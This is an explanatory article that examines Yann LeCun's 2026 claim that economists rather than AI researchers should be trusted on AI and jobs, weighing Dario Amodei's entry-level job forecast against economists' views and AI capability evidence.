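# Yann LeCun's argument that economists, not AI researchers, should be trusted on AI and jobs

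## What did LeCun say, and what was he answering?

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make deep learning the basis of modern AI. In April 2026 he told the public to ignore what AI researchers, himself included, and the heads of AI companies say about the future of jobs, and to listen instead to economists who study technological change. He was answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Amodei had been warning since May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. The two disagree about both that estimate and who is qualified to make one.

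### The people

LeCun joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988, New York University in 2003 and Facebook (now Meta) in 2013, where he was the first director of its AI research laboratory and later its chief AI scientist. He, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their research on deep learning (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). According to the trade publication Capacity, LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and launched AMI Labs. He is its executive chairman, so he too now has an AI company to promote. Amodei was vice-president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before he started Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff in 2021.

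LeCun recommends five economists. Philippe Aghion, of the Collège de France and the London School of Economics, shared the 2025 Nobel prize for work on how innovation drives growth while destroying older businesses. Daron Acemoglu, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shared the 2024 prize for work on institutions and prosperity. Erik Brynjolfsson, at Stanford, studies how AI is affecting the employment of young workers. Andrew McAfee, of MIT's business school, wrote *The Second Machine Age* with Brynjolfsson and studies how digital technology changes companies. David Autor, also at MIT, is a labour economist who has studied for decades how computers and trade change the mix of jobs.

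### Amodei's forecast and its misquotations

The forecast first appeared on 28 May 2025, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). In Axios's paraphrase, Amodei said that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", meaning first jobs in professions such as law, finance, consulting and software, and "spike unemployment to 10-20% in the next one to five years". Axios quoted him directly on a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year, the government balances its budget "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Amodei presented all this as a warning about harm that policy could still soften, and suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue that AI companies earn each time someone uses a model.

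The job-loss figure, half of entry-level white-collar jobs, is a share of one kind of job, while the unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. A trainee who loses a job at a law firm and finds work in a shop adds to the job losses but doesn't change the unemployment rate. A trainee who stops looking for work is no longer counted in the unemployment rate.

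Unemployment could stay well below 20%, the top of Amodei's range, even if half of all entry-level office jobs disappeared. The American unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so about 96 of every 100 people in the labour force had jobs. For unemployment to reach 10%, about 6 of them would have to lose their jobs and remain unemployed; for 20%, about 16 would. If, for illustration, entry-level office jobs were a tenth of all jobs, losing half of them would put about 5 people in 100 out of work. Even if none of the 5 found another job, unemployment would rise only to about 9%. On that assumption, reaching 20% would require heavy losses well outside entry-level office work.

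Much of the later argument was about figures Amodei had not given. By August 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting that he had predicted the end of half of all white-collar jobs. Omitting "entry-level" made the claim far larger, because it then included partners, managers and senior engineers. In April 2026, Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026) opened by attributing to Amodei a warning about up to half of all tech jobs, though the correct version appears further down the article. The tech-jobs version includes senior programmers, whom his forecast did not cover, and omits junior lawyers and consultants.

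In May 2026, LeCun called the idea that AI would erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". Axios, which published the remark in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, did not say whose prediction it was, but Capacity attributed it to Amodei. The figure most likely comes from either the top of Amodei's unemployment range or his line about 20% of people without jobs, and neither is a prediction that a fifth of jobs will disappear. If a fifth of today's American jobs disappeared and everyone who lost one kept looking for work without finding any, unemployment would rise to about 23%, higher than anything Amodei forecast. But if those people moved into new kinds of work, the unemployment rate might hardly change.

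### How Amodei's wording changed

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that "AI will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs", again over one to five years. This is weaker than his 2025 wording because a disrupted job, unlike one that AI has wiped out, can still exist. It is also stronger, because he wrote "will" instead of "could". In the same essay he described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans", which is a claim about work at every level.

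Amodei sounded different at an Anthropic event in New York on 5 May 2026. He argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, and that part "expands to be 100% of what people do", with each person producing perhaps ten times as much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported the remark and Amodei's appeal to the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, noticed that more efficient steam engines raised total coal consumption because people found more uses for cheaper power. Similarly, cheaper legal work would bring in enough new clients to keep lawyers busy. Amodei qualified this almost at once, saying that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under that much strain might suffer a "big disruption".

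In June Amodei took a harder line again. He argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, according to Lichtenberg. By mid-2026 he had added a mechanism that might limit the damage and a reason to doubt it would work in time, but he had not taken back the original figure in any of these remarks.

### What LeCun said, in order

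LeCun was citing economists on this subject almost three years before he attacked Amodei's forecast. On 14 May 2023, while he was still at Meta, the podcast 20VC released *Yann LeCun on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Dominate Humanity*. According to the episode notes, he said after speaking to many economists that "no economist thinks AI will replace jobs". The episode's full title is more cautious, saying that no economists believe AI will replace *all* jobs. That version is much easier to defend and probably nearer to what he meant, since the notes also list a discussion of which jobs were under more immediate threat. He expected the transition to go more slowly than most people anticipated.

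The following month he told the BBC that AI would not put a lot of people out of work permanently, but that nobody could say which jobs would be most prominent in twenty years. TechSpot's report on the interview mentions no economists, so LeCun seems to have offered this as his own opinion.

Press coverage of the later dispute cites no statement by LeCun on jobs from 2025. The prominent objection that year came from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in June that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang predicted that some jobs would become obsolete while many others appeared. Anthropic replied that Amodei stood by his concerns about entry-level work (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*).

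LeCun published his best-known post on X on 18 April 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun's Labor Market Warning* (2026). "Dario is wrong," he wrote, adding that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about what technological revolutions do to the labour market. He advised readers, "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic." Sam is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Yoshua and Geoff are Bengio and Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. He said people should listen instead to economists who had "spent their career studying this", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* lists the five he named.

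LeCun was reacting to a video clip of Amodei, and reports differ on where it came from. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East credits Fox News and quotes Amodei as saying that "50% of all tech jobs, entry-level lawyers, consultants, and finance professionals" would be "completely wiped out", though the wording reads more like a caption than speech. Telecom Live's *Why Yann LeCun says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei knows nothing about the impact* mentions only "a recent TV interview". But when a user on X told LeCun that the clip was six months old, he did not dispute it and replied, "It's still wrong, destructive, and dangerous."

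The best candidate is Amodei's interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025, five months before the post. Lichtenberg associates that interview with entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts, almost the same professions as in the caption. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs*, a weak source that does not name the interview it draws on, quotes Amodei as beginning "If we look at entry-level consultants, lawyers, financial professionals". It also values Anthropic at $183 billion, the figure from the company's September 2025 funding round, which suggests that the interview took place that autumn. The Fox News remarks fit less well. In the extract that Open Magazine's *AI Could Replace Entry-Level Jobs Soon, Warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* prints, he worries about finance, consulting and tech, but he gives no percentage, does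 not mention lawyers, and says "it's hard to predict the future". The *60 Minutes* identification is only probable, however, because the word "tech" in the caption fits the Fox remarks better.

LeCun's reply disputed only part of Amodei's forecast. In the same thread, he said that technological progress shifts some jobs temporarily but never causes long-term mass unemployment. That contradicts Amodei's unemployment figure if the unemployment lasts. It does not contradict the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, because LeCun accepts that past technologies displaced or eliminated whole professions. The two men could agree that those jobs will disappear and still disagree about what happens to the people who would have done them.

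Two days later, on 20 April, LeCun criticised Hinton, who had warned of AI's dangers, including mass job losses, when he left Google in 2023. "I love Geoff," LeCun (2026) wrote in reply to another user, but Hinton "understands even less than Dario" about technological revolutions and the labour market. He repeated the five names, added "etc.", and gave a general rule: "don't listen to AI scientists, as brilliant as they might be", and listen "even less" to the chief executives of AI companies.

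In that post, LeCun wrote that Hinton, a scientist, knows less about the subject than Amodei, a chief executive, but that the public should trust chief executives less than scientists. Knowledge alone can't explain that ranking. In LeCun's argument, both groups lack the relevant training, but chief executives also have a commercial interest. He made that second point in an interview that Axios published on 4 May 2026, where he said that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell".

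In the same interview, LeCun made his own forecasts about AI and jobs, the subject he had told people not to consult him about. He said some roles would disappear, others would emerge, and "everyone is going to be a boss", managing AI agents in place of people. He advised school-leavers to go to college and recommended physics or electrical engineering. This time LeCun was also misquoted. Axios reports that he used the phrase "extremely destructive" about fears of human extinction, but the next day's headline on Angelo (2026), *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, applied it to chief executives who talk up job losses. He had called Amodei's job forecast "destructive" in April, but the remark about depressed teenagers that accompanied the phrase in May concerned extinction as well as work.

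### What changed between 2023 and 2026

LeCun has consistently denied that AI will put large numbers of people out of work for good, and in both 2023 and 2026 he pointed to economists in support. In April 2026 he listed five by name for the first time. All five have published on technology and work, so anyone can check their views. He also told people for the first time not to rely on him on this subject, and to give even less weight to chief executives.

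LeCun's appeal to economists also changed in kind. In 2023 he was reporting what economists thought, and a claim that no economist believes something is false as soon as one does. In 2026 he was telling people whom to believe, and that advice applies whatever the economists conclude. If Acemoglu or Brynjolfsson became alarmed about AI and jobs, anyone following it, including LeCun, would have to take the alarm seriously. In July Fortune (2026) quoted Brynjolfsson as warning that "we are flying blind into one of the most consequential periods in world history" and calling for better evidence on where AI is disrupting work.

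## Is his case for deferring to economists sound?

LeCun has never set out his case in one place. His posts on X in April 2026 and his interview with Axios that May contain five claims:

1. Building AI systems doesn't teach anyone how labour markets work.
2. Chief executives of AI companies gain when their products look powerful.
3. Technology has destroyed occupations throughout history but has never caused long-term mass unemployment.
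4. AI is not qualitatively different from earlier technologies.
5. Alarm about AI does harm of its own.

LeCun concludes that people should take their views on jobs from economists and that AI will not permanently put masses of people out of work. Someone could accept either conclusion without the other. Expertise and interest are reasons to trust one group over another, whatever that group thinks. The historical record and the nature of AI are instead reasons to expect a particular outcome, and they don't depend on who cites them.

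### Expertise

LeCun thinks a tech chief executive knows as much about labour economics as "the head of a Formula 1 racing team knows about thermodynamics", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The comparison is mostly fair, because training neural networks doesn't teach people how labour markets work. If law firms stop hiring trainees, for example, the effect on employment depends on whether cheaper legal work attracts more clients and where the would-be trainees find work instead.

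One user on X objected that Amodei "probably had a lot of contacts across many industries" and must know something. He probably does. Anthropic's customers can tell him which tasks they have given to Claude and whether they plan to hire fewer juniors, long before this shows up in official statistics. But they include only companies that chose to buy AI, and they don't know what happened to the people they didn't hire. His contacts can therefore tell him much more about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, than about unemployment.

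Other users criticized the economists. One wrote that they are "not paid to be right" and that the best investors ignore them. Another cited Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East calls him a 1998 Nobel laureate, but he won the prize in 2008.) LeCun replied that one laureate's single mistake doesn't show that all economists are wrong.

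LeCun is right about the logic, but the kind of mistake Krugman made matters. He misjudged what the internet would become, and his training in economics did little to prevent that. A racing team's head may know little thermodynamics, but a physicist predicting next season's lap times would still need to ask the team about the car. Economists predicting AI's effect on jobs similarly need to ask AI researchers about the technology.

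### Interest

What Anthropic tells investors gives some support to LeCun's charge that chief executives have a vested interest. *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh* (Scherer, 2026) quotes the registration statement for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025. A company that hopes to sell to that market gains if investors believe AI can do office work. In the same passage, though, Anthropic wrote of making those workers "meaningfully more productive", a milder outcome than the one Amodei has warned of.

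Amodei answered the charge of "doom marketing" in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026. He said he discusses remedies in every interview, from tax policy to possible new jobs, and that *The Adolescence of Technology* has five pages on the difference between tasks and jobs. He blamed three-second clips on social media for the impression that his warnings were a stunt. "No doom is coming," he said, "but this is something we should see coming" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics*, 2026). His complaint about clips is reasonable, given how often people have misquoted him, but discussing remedies doesn't rule out a marketing motive. The tax on AI revenue he suggested in 2025 is better evidence of sincerity, because his own company would have to pay it.

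LeCun has since weakened the charge himself. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in October 2026 he called Amodei "completely deluded" and described Amodei's and Altman's warnings that AI could kill everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A wish to sell more products is a poor explanation for warnings that are terrible marketing, and if Amodei is deluded, he believes what he says. LeCun could reply that he was talking about extinction this time, not jobs, or that a warning can frighten the public and still impress investors. But he would still need evidence that Amodei is trying to impress investors.

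LeCun also has a stake in this debate. Claude and ChatGPT are large language models (LLMs), systems that learn mainly by predicting text. His company, AMI Labs, is developing a rival approach, world models, meant to predict how the physical world changes when something acts on it. AMI Labs had recently raised over $1 billion when, in a talk at Brown University (2026), he dismissed the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". In June, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reported his warning of a "big bubble explosion" at the AI labs unless they raise prices. LeCun gains if people think LLMs are a dead end, just as Amodei gains if they think LLMs are powerful. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang also accuses AI leaders of "ulterior reasons" for their warnings,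 and a slowdown in AI would reduce his company's chip sales.

Some economists also work for AI companies. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant impact of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). A strict rule against interested parties would exclude McCrory, even though he is an economist and his finding does not support the warnings of his chief executive, Dario Amodei. (The finding doesn't quite contradict them either, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the next few years.) A suspicious reader could say that Anthropic wants to calm regulators. Because a motive is as easy to find for calm as for alarm, a speaker's interest is a reason to check a claim but a poor guide to whether it is false. The five economists LeCun names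 hold university posts, so conflicts of interest are less of a concern with them.

### History

When a user on X objected that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can replace human agency, LeCun pointed to the record of earlier technologies. Mass unemployment did not last in those cases, in large part because new kinds of work appeared. In 2018, 60% of jobs were in professions that had not existed in 1940, according to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute.

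Tawil also gives a less reassuring case. After the mechanised loom spread in the early nineteenth century, wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply, and many thousands of artisans lost their work. This doesn't contradict LeCun's generalisation, which concerns whole economies. But Amodei's job-loss figure concerns entry-level office work, and the weavers are a precedent for that. The same can happen wherever demand is more or less fixed. In Tawil's example, four checkout kiosks and one supervisor replace four cashiers. The supervisor handles far more shopping than a cashier did, but automatic tills don't make customers buy more food, so any new jobs have to come from outside the shop.

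Berger (2026), a labour market specialist, gives a more careful version of LeCun's position in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*. He is "reasonably confident" that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 that lasts longer. He also expects falling wages and difficult transitions for the workers affected. He has a good question for people who, like Amodei, predict both very rapid growth and mass unemployment: what will the extra output be for? Companies can't keep expanding production unless someone buys what they make, and spending usually creates work somewhere.

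LeCun also told Axios that new technologies have historically taken 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that would be 2037, well after Amodei's five years end in 2030. A delay that long would give workers time to retrain or retire, but it would not prevent the losses. The 15-year figure describes productivity across the economy, so law firms could still stop hiring trainees years before national productivity figures moved.

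LeCun called AI "a good scapegoat" for the layoffs that companies were announcing in early 2026, and thought uncertainty about international trade was probably a much bigger cause. Angelo reports that some sceptics also think companies cut staff for unrelated reasons and blame AI because it is convenient. If they are right, layoff announcements are weak evidence for Amodei's view. Nor do the announcements count much against it, because a company can use AI instead of hiring trainees without laying anyone off.

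### Is AI different?

The historical record is a guide to AI only if AI resembles the technologies in it. LeCun says it does: "It's just another set of tools that makes us more efficient." Amodei doubts this. In Tawil's summary, he argues that earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people obvious things to do, such as loading and operating the machines, whereas AI has improved within a few years, threatens junior staff in many fields at once and is quickly overcoming its weaknesses. Displaced workers have usually moved into tasks that did not exist before. If AI can learn those tasks as fast as people can, workers will have fewer of them to move into. LeCun's reply to the user who raised human agency did not address this, because the history of other technologies can't show that AI is like them.

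Economists don't agree on the point either. Tawil quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks it is possible that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" if researchers build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Korinek's forecast depends on whether researchers will build it, which is a question about AI.

LeCun does have an argument from computer science, which is set out in 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese report. A typical LLM learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, pieces of text about a word long. At three bytes each, 30 trillion tokens come to about 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes in total. Because a small child has seen as much data as the largest models have read, LeCun concludes that training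 on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

If LeCun is right that AI doesn't understand the physical world as a child does, that is more comforting for a plumber than for a trainee lawyer, whose work is largely reading and writing text. AI could take over much entry-level office work without that understanding.

### Why a jobs forecast needs two inputs

Anyone forecasting jobs needs to predict what AI systems will be able to do and by when, and to model how employers, workers and customers will respond. Tawil reduces the whole debate to two similar questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strong the forces creating new jobs are.

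An invented example shows how much each input matters. Suppose the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, will fall by 6 percentage points if AI progress is rapid and by 1 point if it isn't. For a forecaster who puts the chance of rapid progress at 10%, the expected fall is (0.1 × 6) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.5 points. The table also includes a forecaster who puts the chance at 60%, and two who agree on 30% but disagree about how far participation would fall.

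| Chance of rapid progress | Fall if progress is rapid | Fall if it is not | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 points | 1 point | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 6 points | 1 point | 4.0 points |
| 30% | 2 points | 1 point | 1.3 points |
| 30% | 15 points | 1 point | 5.2 points |

The forecasters who put the chance of rapid AI progress at 10% and 60% agree completely about economics, yet one expects a fall in participation nearly three times as large as the other does. The two who both put the chance at 30% disagree only about economics, and their forecasts differ by a factor of four. LeCun's advice would help with the disagreement about economics, because economists are the right people to ask how far participation would fall if AI progress were rapid. But their training doesn't equip them to judge whether the chance of rapid progress is 10% or 60%. An economist who gives a single figure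 for jobs is therefore relying on an estimate of that chance from outside economics, perhaps without noticing.

Some economists are open about this. Berger begins his list of predictions by saying that he is not an AI expert. Others judge for themselves what AI can do. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of about 35. Many of his friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of the claim. Labour economics could not have settled that argument, because Furman was relying on his knowledge of one workplace and his impression of what the tools can do. An experienced lawyer or accountant could make a similar judgement about their own office.

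### The capability evidence

LeCun made his own judgement about AI's capabilities in May 2026, when he told Axios that AI tools were powerful but "still not very good at reasoning". He added that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon. By then there was evidence that AI performed well on office work. Tawil describes GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from tasks in 44 occupations. The tasks take experienced professionals seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than the human answers 83% of the time.

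Then, on 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

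Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, makes the best sceptical case. Alpöge is exceptionally talented and guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks Claude could not have done it alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's own account, which is that he steered them to the right setting and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus's point counts against the idea that AI no longer needs experts. It does little to defend the remark about reasoning, since Claude outpaced a leading mathematician at some of the hardest reasoning there is. The people who were wrong here had also expected too little. Predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s in July, and still to 2035 just before the announcement.

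Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for AI, because a computer can check the answer. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof as almost unreadable, and few clients would accept a legal memo that nobody could read. The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The model still fell short on most projects, and a freelance project is more self-contained than a job. But a sixteenfold rise in about a year makes it hard to be confident that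 AI's limits will protect office workers for long.

LeCun's view had shifted slightly before these November results. In the October interview with Fortune he was as scornful of Amodei as ever. However, the Korean article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that on 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that current AI only reproduces knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Software is one of the professions in Amodei's forecast. In the others, much of a trainee's work is reproducing existing knowledge. A junior lawyer, for example, looks up what courts have decided and summarises it for someone senior.

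### Does alarm do harm?

LeCun's evidence that job warnings cause harm is thin. He told Axios that a small proportion of high school students are "actually kind of depressed" because they have read that AI will take their jobs and cause human extinction. Angelo notes that no research yet shows how job warnings affect these students. In a Gallup poll, 31% of people aged 14 to 29 said they were anxious or angry about AI's development, up from 22% a year before. The rise fits LeCun's claim, but the poll doesn't separate job warnings from everything else people read about AI. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the Berkeley machine-learning pioneer also calls talk of superintelligence "very, very harmful", including to the young. But this is a different subject from job warnings, and Jordan is another AI scientist speaking outside his field.

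LeCun's argument is stronger when he talks about the decisions people base on forecasts. According to Brown University's report of his talk, he has met many students who think college may not be worth it, and a student who gives up a degree because of a mistaken forecast is worse off for a whole career. But false reassurance can also hurt students, such as one who borrows heavily to enter a profession that is about to stop hiring. Since the harm depends on whether the forecast is right, it can't be a reason to think the forecast is wrong.

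### Can LeCun leave himself out?

LeCun told people not to listen to him about jobs and then told them there would be no mass unemployment. This is consistent if he is only passing on what economists have found. But then he should be about as sure as they are, and he says "never" where Berger is only "reasonably confident."

LeCun's claim that "Dario is wrong" is harder to defend on those terms. Amodei's lack of training in labour economics is a reason to give his forecast less weight, but it doesn't make the forecast false. To say that it is false, LeCun needs an argument about what will happen, and the one he gives depends on AI being like earlier technologies. On that question he has no need to exclude himself, since he knows far more about neural networks than the economists he recommends. But Hinton and Bengio know as much about them as he does and, as Forlini points out, are deeply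 worried about AI while he is not. Economists who take LeCun's word on what AI can become are still relying on an AI scientist, and his two fellow laureates disagree with him.

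## What do the economists he named say?

Daron Acemoglu, one of the five economists LeCun recommends, thinks Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs is unrealistic. He also thinks AI will be able to do a tenth of tasks or jobs within ten years, which he says would be hugely disruptive. The other four disagree with him and with each other about how much AI will raise productivity, whose skills will lose value and whether automation reduces the total number of jobs. In July 2026 Acemoglu, Brynjolfsson, Autor and, according to press reports, LeCun signed a public warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did.

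### How automation removes and creates jobs

Economists often analyse automation with a model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which they summarised in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In the model, making anything requires a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. A law firm's tasks might include searching old cases, drafting contracts and calming an anxious client.

When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work, an effect called displacement. Two other effects push demand for labour back up. If the machine is cheaper than the workers, prices fall, customers buy more, and the firm needs extra people for tasks machines still can't do. Technology also creates new tasks, such as designing websites, which nobody did in 1980.

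Suppose AI displaces 20 jobs in an industry. Higher demand brings back 8 and new tasks add 10, so the industry loses 2 jobs overall. If new tasks had added 14, it would have gained 2. In the model, the gains don't have to match the loss.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worry especially about machines that are barely better than the people they replace. An automated phone line displaces a receptionist but may save so little money that prices hardly fall. If higher demand had brought back 1 job in the example instead of 8, the net loss would have been 9. Mediocre AI that is just good enough for employers to use can therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI. Today's AI could still reduce employment even if LeCun's low opinion of it is right.

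In this example, Amodei's job-loss figure is a forecast of the 20 jobs lost, while LeCun's denial of lasting mass unemployment is about the net loss of 2. The 18 new jobs might not go to the people who lost the 20.

### Acemoglu: sceptical, but less than he was

Business Insider published an interview with Acemoglu about Amodei's forecast on 22 April 2026, four days after LeCun's first post, according to MIT Stone Center's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning* (2026). Acemoglu made the same charge as LeCun about incentives, saying that technologists are prone to "motivated reasoning" because believing in their models helps them compete and raise money. He also thought Amodei might be overlooking how "messy" office jobs are. He considers coding, translation and customer service vulnerable, but said that even in those jobs people interpret, empathise and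 solve problems in ways that AI can't easily copy.

He was still concerned about the outcome. He expected many workers' skills to lose value, and Kashmir Reader's *Nobel economist challenges Anthropic CEO’s ‘white-collar bloodbath’ prediction* (2026) quotes him as saying that "democracy won't survive" if the United States loses 20% of its jobs. He did not predict that such a loss would happen.

By July he had changed his view a little. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that the acceleration in AI at the end of 2025 had surprised him, particularly in coding and simple cognitive tasks. He still called Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs "unrealistic", but he said that AI could "definitely" do a tenth of tasks, or a tenth of jobs, within ten years.

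Guggenheim summarises this as 10% job displacement, which goes further than what Acemoglu said. Employers may still give a job to a person even if AI could do it. And if AI could do 10% of the tasks in every job, it might not be able to do any job entirely. Even if employers cut a tenth of all jobs, higher demand and new tasks would bring some of them back.

Still, his estimate is closer to Amodei's than his tone suggests. If entry-level office jobs were a tenth of all jobs, as in the earlier illustration, losing half of them over five years would remove 5% of all jobs, or 1% a year. A tenth of all jobs over ten years is also 1% a year. On that assumption the two men disagree mainly about where the losses would fall, and about whether employers will actually replace everyone they could. (Amodei's range starts at one year, though, and at that speed the gap is large.)

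Acemoglu's estimate has also risen. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that companies would find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks within a decade. His newer estimate isn't strictly comparable, because the 2024 figure left out tasks that AI could do but not profitably. But he changed his mind because of a development in AI that his training in economics had not helped him foresee.

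### Autor: what happens to expertise

Autor is more hopeful about the value of human work. "Technology automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work," he told a Wall Street Journal panel in June 2026, according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* He did not expect judgement, empathy and know-how to lose all economic value. In its map of the debate, the Carnegie Endowment paper puts Autor (with an asterisk) among "the excited", Acemoglu among "the patient" and Amodei among "the alarmed".

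His recent research is about which part of a job the machine takes over. In *Expertise* (2025), he and Neil Thompson compared American occupations over four decades. Computers took over the simpler parts of an accounting clerk's work and left the harder problems, so pay rose but fewer people qualified and employment fell. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more skilled parts. Pay fell, and employment grew because more people could do what was left.

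Amodei's forecast does not cover the possibility that AI lowers wages while employment grows. If AI does the legal research that once required years of training, law firms might employ more people at much lower pay. Entry-level jobs would not disappear and unemployment would not rise, but a law degree would be worth far less.

LeCun's appeal to history also depends on Autor's work, perhaps more than he realises. The 60% figure for jobs in new professions comes from *New Frontiers* (2024), by Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues. They also found that automation had eroded demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than in the previous four decades, while the boost to demand from innovations that create new work had not grown to compensate. The record is therefore less comforting for recent decades than for the whole period.

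Autor is also known for research on the American towns that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports after 2000. Many had still not recovered more than a decade later, even though national unemployment was low for part of that time. This is a problem for LeCun, because it shows that a shock can do lasting damage without causing mass unemployment. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, Autor discussed why a cheque cannot compensate workers for lost dignity. That is a problem for Amodei, whose remedies include a universal basic income.

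### Brynjolfsson and McAfee: design and speed

Brynjolfsson agrees with LeCun about unemployment and partly with Amodei about entry-level jobs. In an August 2026 Washington Post interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he predicted that by 2030 AI would be "enormously more capable" and unemployment would look "unremarkable". Amodei's five-year forecast also ends in 2030, so one of the two will be clearly wrong. But Brynjolfsson called the harm to entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening", basing this partly on his own payroll data. He warned that companies that stop hiring beginners will later have no experienced staff to promote.

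He thinks the result depends on what people build. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argued that AI designed to imitate people makes them easy to replace and weakens their bargaining power, while AI that helps them do new things keeps them necessary. An employer could use the same model to do a junior's work or, like one company he mentioned in August, to train juniors faster. He thinks American tax policy pushes managers towards replacing workers because it favours capital over labour.

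Acemoglu also wants AI that complements workers, but he and Brynjolfsson disagree about productivity. In February, Acemoglu argued in *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), an episode of the podcast Me, Myself, and AI, that AI's gains had not yet appeared. In August, Brynjolfsson pointed out that American productivity was growing at over 2% a year, the best sustained run since the late 1990s. That figure covers the whole economy and doesn't measure how much of the growth came from AI.

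McAfee's doctorate is in business administration, so he is an economist only in a loose sense, but he knows how companies adopt technology. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), he and Brynjolfsson wrote that there had never been a better time to have special skills, or a worse one to have only ordinary skills. In *Generally Faster* (2024), a paper he wrote as a visiting fellow at Google, McAfee argued that generative AI would affect the economy sooner than steam or electricity did, because people already own the devices they need and can give instructions in plain language. That argument is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark that new technologies take 15 years to deliver their productivity gains.

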